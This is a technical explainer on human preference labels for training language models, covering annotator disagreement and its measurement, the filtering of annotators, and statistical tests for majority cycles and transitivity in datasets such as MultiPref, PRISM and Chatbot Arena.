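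Community Alignment has more votes per prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They told annotators to rely on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Many labelling projects instead give annotators a rubric, so disagreement partly reflects differences in how they interpret it.

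Its drawback is that annotators name only their favourite. Suppose ten people choose among A, B, C and D, and the votes are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Four people prefer A to B and three prefer B to A. The other three didn't say which of the two they prefer, so the share who prefer A to B could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A developer who wants a full preference matrix has to estimate the missing preferences with a model or collect more labels.

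The responses in Community Alignment also differ from each other more than usual. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues put everyday questions to 21 language models, a set of four samples from one model included an answer reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the responses all reflect similar values, annotators have little chance to show that their own values differ. Asking a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and the dataset uses this technique. It makes differences between people easier to learn, but it also makes the rate of disagreement in the dataset a poor guide to how often people would disagree about a policy's ordinary output.

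PRISM has detailed information about individuals. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited participants born in 75 countries, surveyed their values, and had them talk to 21 models about subjects they chose. Participants rated the responses on a slider, with no guidelines about what makes a response good. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes training personalised models on these data and says few datasets have the features this requires. But each conversation belongs to one participant, so PRISM can't show how a population divides on a pair of responses.

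*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) removed much of the disagreement among its annotators. At least three people rated each response, and two more were added when the first three differed widely. The published dataset uses the three ratings that agreed best, omits about a tenth of the samples because those ratings were still too far apart, and gives aggregated scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later released the individual labels, including those for pairs that the original had excluded, so their release is better for studying disagreement.

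### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two people label the same 100 pairs:

| | Second annotator: A | Tie | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: A** | 30 | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| **Tie** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **B** | 10 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 45 | 15 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 30 + 5 + 25 = 60 pairs. Some of that would happen by luck. If each had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.45² + 0.15² + 0.40², or 38.5%, of pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck the annotators achieved:

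$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.60 - 0.385}{1 - 0.385} \approx 0.35$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when one label dominates. For example, two people who each pick B at random 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, but their kappa is zero.

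Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie, and the weighted kappa for the table above is 0.41. By this measure, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2 with all its labels restored.

Quality managers often read a low kappa as a sign of bad work, but honest differences of opinion lower it too. Take two-way choices without ties, shown in random order. If a share $0.5 + m$ of people prefer one response, so that $m$ is the margin, two randomly drawn people agree with probability $0.5 + 2m^2$. Chance agreement is one half, which gives

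$$\kappa = 4m^2$$

with $m^2$ averaged over all the pairs. If people divided 60–40 on every pair, kappa would be 0.04 even if every one of them read carefully and answered sincerely. At 80–20 it would be 0.36. Nor does a single kappa show how the disagreement is spread. Raw agreement of 65% could come from a split of about 77–23 on every pair, or from perfect agreement on 30% of pairs and an even division on the rest.

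With labels from two annotator pools, a developer can also separate disagreement within pools from disagreement between them. Let $p_c$ and $p_e$ now stand for the shares of crowdworkers and experts who prefer A. Two crowdworkers agree with probability $p_c^2 + (1-p_c)^2$, and the same formula applies to two experts. A crowdworker and an expert agree with probability $p_c p_e + (1-p_c)(1-p_e)$. The average of the two within-pool rates exceeds this by exactly $(p_c - p_e)^2$. If 70% of crowdworkers and 50% of experts prefer A, agreement averages 54% within the pools and is 50% across them. The gap is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 difference between the pools. Even a sizeable difference between pools therefore produces a small gap, and detecting it takes many response pairs. MultiPref has labels from two people in each pool on every response pair, so it can be used for this calculation.

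### What changes with the annotator pool

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) uses MultiPref to examine how much it matters which pool of annotators a developer hires. MultiPref had assumed that annotators of the same kind do not vary, and left the question for later work. The assumption fails, because the two experts assigned to a pair of responses disagreed 50.1% of the time. Some of these disagreements may be mild, with one expert calling a tie where the other chose a winner.

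Two annotators who disagree have no majority, so a comparison of the crowdworker and expert pools depends heavily on how it treats split pairs. Jha avoided this problem by concentrating on the 2,885 pairs (27.6% of the total) on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, and in the other disagreements one pool chose a tie. If every split pool is counted as a tie, those 265 reversals make up 2.5% of all pairs, whereas resolving splits in favour of response A raises the share of reversals to 29.8%. Jha considers 9.2% a floor because pairs on which neither pool is split tend to be easier.

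The human judgments from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench benchmark gave similar results. On 246 comparable items, Zheng and colleagues and the experts they recruited gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

These reversals could occur even if experts and crowdworkers wanted the same things. Suppose 80% of people in a single pool prefer A on every pair, and two groups of two are drawn from it at random. When both groups agree internally, they will still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. A fair test would shuffle the four labels on each pair between "crowd" and "expert" many times, then check whether the real division produces more reversals than the shuffled ones. Jha reports no such test. The 9.2% reversal rate is still good evidence that a label from two people is unstable, even when they agree.

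The models' win rates are better evidence of a difference between the pools. Replacing the expert labels with the crowd labels changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so chance alone would typically change a win rate by only around one point. The pools probably favour somewhat different models, although a few prolific annotators with unusual tastes could also cause shifts of this size.

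Both pools nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, but Jha shows that this is weak evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the pool. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points, while changing the pool shifts the gap between two models' win rates with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The two models 0.8 points apart therefore had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the pairs, at least one model changed rank 28% of the time. If more models shared the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one change in rank would be 86% with ten models and 99.97% with twenty. These projections assume that the shifts are independent and normally distributed, which six models are too few to check.

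We can infer even less about training from a stable ranking, because each pair is a separate training example. When the pools prefer different responses in a pair, the choice of pool determines which one the policy learns to produce. Jha expects reward models to reproduce such differences but tested only AI judges.

The three judges, two Qwen models and one Gemma model, agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. These figures cover only the pairs on which a judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, which guards against position bias. Over all the sampled pairs, the difference was between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reached zero. The cause is unknown, but Jha suggests, without having tested it, that these models may have learned from preference data that came mostly from paid crowdworkers.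 A report of how often a judge agrees with people is incomplete unless it specifies which people.

### Mistakes, unclear prompts and differences of taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues went through pairs on which annotators had preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such pairs make up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had significant preferences in both directions. The researchers read a sample from each dataset and noted what might have divided people, allowing several causes per pair:

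| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |

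Length was the most common cause of disagreement. When asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Some people want the considerations laid out, and others want a short reply. Research on human preference labels has often found that annotators favour long answers on average, but many individual annotators don't.

Annotators may disagree because a prompt is underspecified and they interpret it differently. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described the server in the first person, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable interpretations, and a sentence of clarification from the user would probably have resolved the disagreement.

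Annotators who want the same thing can still disagree about a response that contains an error, because one notices the false statement and another misses it or thinks it trivial. A developer who treats this disagreement as a difference in values would be training the policy to state falsehoods to some of its users.

Refusals are rare in HelpSteer2 but common in MultiPref, which includes prompts written to provoke harmful answers. People disagree about whether a model should refuse and about how it should do so, for example by lecturing the user or by suggesting where to find help. The mix of causes of disagreement therefore depends on a dataset's prompts as well as its annotators, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a new dataset.

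Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. If an annotator clicked at random on a pair that differed in length, the method would attribute any resulting disagreement to length. The study does establish that most disputed pairs contain a difference on which careful people could reasonably disagree. Community Alignment could provide more direct evidence of the causes, since its annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words.

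### Several acceptable answers

People may also disagree because both responses are fine and the question makes them pick one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed the forced choice. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts on local subjects. Three of them saw each prompt with three responses and marked each response as acceptable or not. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

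Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of their judgments. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by two or more of the three raters. A method that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard the others.

Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If each of them had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The observed 79% therefore shows that the raters were easy to satisfy, not that they agreed on which responses deserved approval. Chua and colleagues also report that response A was the top response on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for B and 14 for C, although A and B had majority approval about equally often. But 44 prompts had no unique top response, so the rule for breaking ties may account for much of A's lead.

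The 70% figure holds regardless of what the raters agreed on, and it affects how to interpret a narrow margin. If people would accept either response, a policy that gives the less popular one does little harm. But if 60% want A and the other 40% find A useless, the same vote count describes a much worse outcome. Adding one question about whether each response is acceptable can distinguish these cases, which a forced choice alone cannot do.

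### Answers without a stable preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they hold no opinion. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked about the same political issue again months later. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some preference labels also come from annotators who have no opinion on the question, and that developers should find out how many do before deciding how to combine the labels.

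Their clearest evidence comes from PRISM, where some participants happened to rate an identical exchange more than once. One person said "Hello", received the same greeting from the same model on three occasions, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by 15 points or more. They attributed 25 of these to the person having no real preference. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a judgment on the spot and could have weighed the response in more than one way. For example, one participant gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model.

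These 44 cases were chosen because their ratings differed, so they can't show how common such instability is. The paper also counts 136 inconsistent ratings among 683 pairs of similar items, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, and different scores for different responses aren't necessarily inconsistent. PRISM participants also saw several responses at once in the opening turn, so the same greeting might look better beside a poor alternative than beside a good one.

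The wording of a request can change a judgment too. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

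### Repeat labels and other tests

The most useful test for telling these causes apart is to show the same person the same pair again. Suppose 60% of answers favor A. This could happen because everyone has a firm opinion and 60% of people always choose A, or because nobody has a firm opinion and each person chooses A with probability 0.6 every time. Two different people agree 52% of the time in both cases, so ordinary labels aren't enough to distinguish them. But when the same person answers twice, the two answers always match in the first case and match only 52% of the time in the second.

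More generally, let $q$ be one person's probability of choosing A on any occasion. Then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where the variance is taken across people. A large difference means that people hold distinct and stable preferences. If the difference is close to zero, the disagreement comes from variation within each person, and a policy tailored to individuals would have nothing to learn.

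Other causes need other checks:

| Cause of the split | What to collect | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Items with only one relevant response | The annotator picks an irrelevant one |
| A missed error | A fact-check shown before a second vote | The split shrinks |
| An unclear prompt | Labels on versions that spell out each reading | People agree within each version |
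| Taste or values | Repeat labels, and many pairs per person | Each person leans the same way again and again |
| Several good answers | A question about acceptability | Most people accept both |
| No stable preference | Repeat labels on the same pair | People contradict their own earlier answers |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answer. A 5% repeat rate adds only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They also estimate that judging one annotator's reliability takes 15 to 20 repeats. At the recommended rate, the median Community Alignment annotator, who made 67 choices, would supply only three to five, which is enough to estimate reliability across the whole pool but too few to judge an individual.

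Consistency is limited evidence, because an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" may answer the same way every time and still be judging something different from everyone else. Finding that out requires asking annotators how they understood the instructions.

### The case against filtering people out

Many developers deal with disagreement by removing the people or items that cause it. Wang and colleagues improved their guidelines and filtered HelpSteer2 at several stages, excluding about half of all annotations, because noisy labels can degrade a reward model. The weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.791, and a reward model trained on the filtered data ranked first on RewardBench in June 2024 with 92.0%. But RewardBench can't measure what the filtering did to pairs on which people legitimately differ, because every pair in it has a known better response.

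Selecting labels for agreement also inflates the agreement score, so it no longer measures how much the annotators agreed. Among any five votes between two responses, at least three must be the same. Keeping the three votes that agree best would therefore produce unanimity on every pair, even if the annotators had voted at random. HelpSteer2 used finer ratings and collected five of them for only some items, so the effect there was smaller but in the same direction. The filtered data therefore show wider margins than the population has.

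Filtering annotators by their consistency seems fairer because it doesn't directly penalise unpopular opinions, but it can still change the overall verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent PluriHarms annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so removing the inconsistent annotators made the combined judgment stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as a sign that unreliable labels had biased the data towards permissiveness.

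Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary among randomly chosen prompts, rather than by using repeat labels. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones within a theme would therefore score as less consistent than someone who condemns them all equally, so the filter may have removed discerning annotators along with careless ones. Discarding either half of the annotators also changed some verdicts. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, keeping only the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and keeping only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

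Screening annotators by personal characteristics would not help either. In their analysis, age, education, politics and similar traits explained almost none of the variation in consistency. Inconsistency also varied gradually across the pool, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove.

Developers need to guard against annotators who click without reading. Community Alignment relied mainly on checks that don't depend on agreeing with the majority, so a person with rare tastes can pass them all. In its attention tests, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one of the four responses would be an essay. Reviewers also read annotators' explanations, looking for poor or copied text. Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Developers can also give unreliable annotators less weight instead of none, and should keep the excluded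 labels so that others can check whether the trained policy depends on leaving them out.

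## Testing whether the preferences form cycles

Even if annotators disagree, a developer has little to gain from a game-based method except in two situations. The best responses may form a majority cycle, in which case no ranking matches the majority's choices. Or a Condorcet winner may exist but not get the highest score, as happened to blue in the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues. If one score per response ranks the responses in the same order as the majority does, a policy that maximises the score and a Nash policy end up at the same response when trained without a penalty.

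It is enough to look for cycles of three responses, because any longer majority cycle contains one, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves. The paper also proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, responses can be given scores that agree with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The hard part is deciding whether a cycle in the votes also exists in the population.

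### Where a cycle in the votes comes from

One person's answers can form a cycle even if that person has a firm ranking. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 68% of the comparisons. We would expect that rate if each person had a firm ranking but gave the opposite answer 20% of the time. Someone who ranks three responses A, B, C and gives the opposite answer that often will produce a cycle on the three pairs 16% of the time.

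Slips of this kind cannot create a majority cycle in the population if everyone is equally prone to them. They might turn an 80–20 preference into 68–32, for example, but most answers would still favor the same option. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be defensible, since someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

Pooling the preferences of people who are each consistent can also produce a cycle, as with the three annotators in the earlier example. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes the same effect in a language model's choices, where several coherent orderings look incoherent once pooled.

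Such a cycle may exist in only part of the population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example with two language groups and three models. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, each by 80–20. Spanish speakers differ only in preferring model 3 to model 1, also by 80–20, so their preferences form a cycle. If English speakers make up 51% of the pooled votes, model 1 is a Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always picks it. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the Nash policy splits its choices almost equally between the two. A small change in who was recruited can therefore make a real cycle appear or disappear in the pooled votes.

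The third source is sampling error. With only a few votes per pair, the data can easily show a cycle even if the population's preferences have none and no annotator makes a mistake.

### How often a few labels show a false cycle

Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences don't form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model fits them almost perfectly, since it predicts from the first two percentages that 59.9% of people prefer A to C.

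Now let five randomly chosen people vote on each pair, with different people for each. The majority prefers A to B with probability 0.593, B to C with the same probability, and A to C with probability 0.683. The votes can form a cycle in two ways:

- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with probability 0.593 × 0.593 × 0.317 = 0.112;
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, with probability 0.407 × 0.407 × 0.683 = 0.113.

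Such triples show a false cycle 22% of the time. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, the figure would be 25%, so five votes per pair barely distinguish these preferences from random answers.

| True preferences (A over B, B over C, A over C) | False cycles with 5 labels per pair | False cycles with 101 labels per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 | 22% | 4% |
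| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.8% | almost none |

Getting the middle row below 1% takes about 185 labels per pair. A synthetic game with preferences near 0.90 hardly ever shows the problem.

Having the same people judge all three pairs helps. If five people each give a consistent ranking and all six rankings are equally likely, the majority preferences form a cycle 6.9% of the time, compared with 25% when a different five judge each pair. The rate is lower because each person's votes must fit a single ranking, which links the vote totals for the three pairs.

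A false cycle can make the Nash policy mix responses when always producing one of them would be better. In a three-response cycle, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the five-vote samples favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each by 3–2. The estimated margins are equal, so the policy produces each response a third of the time. Under the true preferences, a policy that always produced A would beat it in 55% of comparisons.

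A more lopsided sample does more harm. If A beats B 4–1 and the other two results are unchanged, the large margin between A and B pushes probability onto C. The Nash policy then produces C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each, even though C is actually the worst of the three. A policy that always produced A would win 57% of comparisons against this one. Here it helps that a Bradley–Terry model can't represent cycles. Fitted to the same votes, it would have put A first, because A won six of its ten votes, C five and B four.

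These losses are modest because false cycles mostly arise among responses that people like about equally, so a policy can't lose much by choosing the wrong one. But a developer who adopted a game-based method because of such cycles would end up with a more complicated method and a slightly worse policy.

### Weak and strong transitivity

A test for cycles can define their absence as weak stochastic transitivity. Preferences satisfy this condition if, whenever at least half of people prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C, at least half also prefer A to C. It is called "stochastic" because it applies to preference probabilities, not to a single person's fixed choices.

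Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. If A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C must be at least as strong as the stronger of those two preferences. For example, if A beats B by 60–40 and B beats C by 70–30, then A must beat C by at least 70–30. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) also defines a moderate version, under which A must beat C by at least the smaller of the two margins, here 60–40.

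Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model satisfy all three conditions. The population in the colour experiment meets the weak and moderate conditions but not the strong one, because blue beat green by only 60–40 while red, which lost to blue, beat green unanimously. Red could therefore outscore the Condorcet winner. This cannot happen when the strong condition holds and every pair has the same number of votes, because a response that beats another also does at least as well against every third response and so collects more votes in total. Weak transitivity guarantees that a suitable set of scores exists, but only strong transitivity guarantees that the usual fitting procedure puts the responses in the right order.

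### A test that can confirm transitivity

Most older tests start from the assumption that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against it. With few labels, they will usually find none, which tells a developer only that the sample was small. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, reverses the burden of proof. The test assumes that weak transitivity fails and accepts it only if the votes make every possible cycle implausible. It works as follows:

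1. Collect the same number of labels, $n$, on every pair of responses.
2. For each triple, write down three shares going round the circle: the share preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle in one direction needs all three to be at least one half, and a cycle in the other direction needs all three to be at most one half.
3. For each direction, add up the evidence against it. Every share $x$ on the wrong side of one half contributes $2n\,[x\ln(2x) + (1-x)\ln(2-2x)]$, which is zero at one half and grows as the share moves away.
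4. Keep the smaller of the two sums, since the more plausible cycle is the one that must be ruled out.
5. Repeat for every triple and take the smallest result as the test statistic $T$.
6. Conclude that the preferences are transitive if $T$ exceeds 4.23, which limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to about 5%. The thresholds for 10% and 1% are 2.95 and 7.29.

Suppose 100 labels per pair exactly matched the true preferences in the example. The shares for A over B, B over C and C over A would be 0.55, 0.55 and 0.40. For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, only the last share is on the wrong side of 0.5, and it contributes 4.03. For the opposite cycle, the first two are on the wrong side and contribute 1.00 each. $T$ is the smaller total, 2.00, so the test can't confirm transitivity even at the 10% level. With the same shares and 212 labels per pair, the test would confirm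 it at the 5% level. At \$1.30 per label, that would cost about \$830 for three responses to one prompt.

With five labels per pair, votes of 4–1 for A over B, 4–1 for B over C and 5–0 for A over C give a value of only 3.85. No realistic human dataset with a few labels per pair could pass the test.

The threshold does not depend on the number of responses, which is unusual for a test that checks so many triples at once. Toyoda proves this by showing that the worst case for any number of responses is the same as for three. But a larger set of responses generally needs more labels, because more triples must all pass. In simulations with 100 to 900 labels per pair, a population with a 60–40 cycle never passed in 2,000 runs. When the true preferences were the worst case for the test, the rate of false passes stayed close to the intended 5%.

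The test requires every pair to have the same number of labels and all labels to be independent. Human datasets rarely meet these requirements, and labels may not be independent when one person judges several related pairs. Toyoda lists uneven and incomplete data as future work.

A triple that fails the test should be counted as a cycle only if all three of its majorities are individually significant. With 100 labels per pair, each majority would need at least 59 votes to reach the 5% level. Many triples will neither pass the test nor have three significant majorities, and for those the data are inconclusive.

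### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a remainder

A yes-or-no test leaves out how badly scores fit. The Hodge decomposition, a technique from the mathematics of flows on networks, measures this. It starts from the log-odds of each preference, $\ell_{ij} = \log\big(P(i \succ j)/P(j \succ i)\big)$, and divides them into two parts:

$$\ell_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

The scores $r$ are fitted by least squares. The differences $r_i - r_j$ are the ranking part, and the remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. With three responses and the same number of labels for each pair, the cyclic part is the same for every pair and equals the sum of the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A, divided by three. If the sum is zero, the scores fit the log-odds exactly.

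Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which fitted scores describe the preferences poorly even though there is no majority cycle. A beats B and A beats C, each with log-odds of 0.4, or about 60–40. B beats C with log-odds of 2, or about 88–12. Adding the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so the cyclic part is 0.67 on each pair. The fitted scores are 0.27 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.80 for C, which ranks B first although A beats both of the others.

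The cyclic share below is the fraction of the squared log-odds that scores leave unexplained:

| Example | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority cycle | Strong transitivity | Cyclic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-cycle example | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | No | Holds | 0% |
| Five annotators, tomato question | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | No | Holds | 5% |
| Xing's example | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.60 | No | Fails | 31% |
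| Three annotators in a cycle | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Yes | Fails | 100% |

A positive cyclic share means only that one score per response can't reproduce the strength of every preference, so it isn't evidence of a majority cycle.

Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention. In this model, the log-odds equal the real difference in quality multiplied by the share of that difference annotators notice. Annotators easily spot a garbled answer, so even a small difference in quality may produce a lopsided vote, but they may miss a factual error in fluent prose and split almost evenly. When attention varies from pair to pair, no set of scores fits, even if everyone would agree on a single ranking after careful thought. A small cyclic share doesn't guarantee quality either, because scores can perfectly represent a consistent bias, such as a preference for familiar formats.

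Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build the same split into a preference model. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each response both a score and a vector, and adds the two kinds of comparison:

$$s(y_i \succ y_j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The second term is the General Preference Model described earlier, where the matrix $W$ makes the term change sign when the responses swap places. Huang and colleagues prove that vectors of any fixed size can't, on their own, represent every cycle together with a response that beats all its members. Adding the separate score removes that limit. On synthetic data with three cyclic responses and one better response, the hybrid learned faster and more accurately than vectors alone.

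The gains on ordinary data were small. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model picks good responses from a set of candidates, the hybrid built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.95% and a Bradley–Terry model averaged 70.10%. With Gemma-2B, their best scores were 57.63% and 55.93%, respectively. The average for one of the Llama versions rose by 0.58 points when a component meant to improve it was removed, so differences of this size are hard to attribute to cycles.

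The model also shouldn't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The split between the ranking and the cyclic term is unique only if the cyclic term averages to zero for each response. Huang and colleagues' model meets this condition if its vectors average to zero, but in a trained model the average was about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the cyclic term may have absorbed part of the ranking.

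### Why theory predicts cycles almost everywhere

Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three people each rank $n$ responses, the probability of a majority cycle is at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$ for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so a cycle becomes nearly certain as $n$ grows. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so the result seems to rule out scores.

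If all rankings are equally likely, an assumption called impartial culture, the majority preferences of three people form a cycle on a given triple of responses 5.6% of the time. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate triples that form cycles independently, so the probability of at least one cycle is 44% or more. With 300 responses, it exceeds 99%.

Impartial culture is unrealistic because it assumes every response is equally likely to be a person's favourite. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. Each person picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The theorem requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, and its constants depend on those limits and on the number of people.

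But under the Luce model, the probability that a random person prefers $i$ to $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where $\lambda$ is the weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\log \lambda$ as the score, so the population as a whole has no majority cycle. The cycles in the theorem appear because a fixed number of people rank an ever larger number of responses. These cycles are real if those people are the whole group whose wishes matter, such as a committee of three, but if they are a sample of annotators, the cycles are false, like those in the five-vote example.

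Liu and colleagues also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses $n$ grows. For three people, the probability of one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. When there is no Condorcet winner, the Nash policy spreads its probability over several responses, which they count as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. In a Luce population with different weights, however, the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner. A policy that mixed several responses there would do so because there were few annotators, not because the population was divided.

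They also calculate that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. This calculation avoids the problem of small samples, but it assumes that every mixture is equally likely, and nobody knows how close real populations come to that.

A real cycle doesn't always affect the target. In an example by Liu and colleagues with four responses, the first three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote, so the Nash policy always produces the fourth. The policy mixes several responses only when the best ones form a cycle.

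### What Chatbot Arena votes show

The largest public collection of human comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Several groups have looked for cycles among the models in this data, rather than among individual responses.

Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, after removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. The cyclic share was 4.2%. To estimate how much of this was noise, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, simulated votes from it 2,000 times with the real number of votes on each pair, and calculated the share each time. The average was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations reached the observed value. The excess is therefore probably real but tiny. After allowing for noise, reducing the votes to one score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, whereas an evenly balanced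 vote carries one bit.

Gharat and colleagues examined seven sets of votes on models that write text, answer questions about images, search the web or generate pictures and videos. Four came from Chatbot Arena's leaderboards and three from public datasets. None satisfied strong transitivity and only three satisfied weak transitivity, but all seven had a Condorcet winner.

The evidence for the violations is weaker than the evidence for the winners. Gharat and colleagues use the observed vote shares without accounting for sampling error, and one of their cycles, among image generators, consists of majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. A 51% majority needs about 6,800 votes to be significant at the 5% level. In the three public datasets, they required only one vote per pair. Strong transitivity is especially easy to violate by chance, because it fails whenever one estimate falls slightly below another.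 Among the image generators, it fails because A beats D with 63% and D beats C, but A beats C with only 60%. The evidence that A is the winner in the same table is much stronger, since A beats every other model with at least 60%.

Khalaf and colleagues reached a similar result from votes on newer models. A maximal lottery can spread its probability over several models, but for the pooled votes it put all of it on one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any cycles among lower-ranked models therefore did not affect the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did noticeably worse with speakers of some languages, so the absence of a cycle at the top does not mean that everyone agrees.

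Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a different way that scores fail, using 1.8 million votes. Under Luce's choice axiom, which underlies the Bradley–Terry model, the odds between two models can be calculated from their results against other models. Votes between closely related models were more one-sided than this predicts. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The actual log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of one model, 1.26 times between different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same company.

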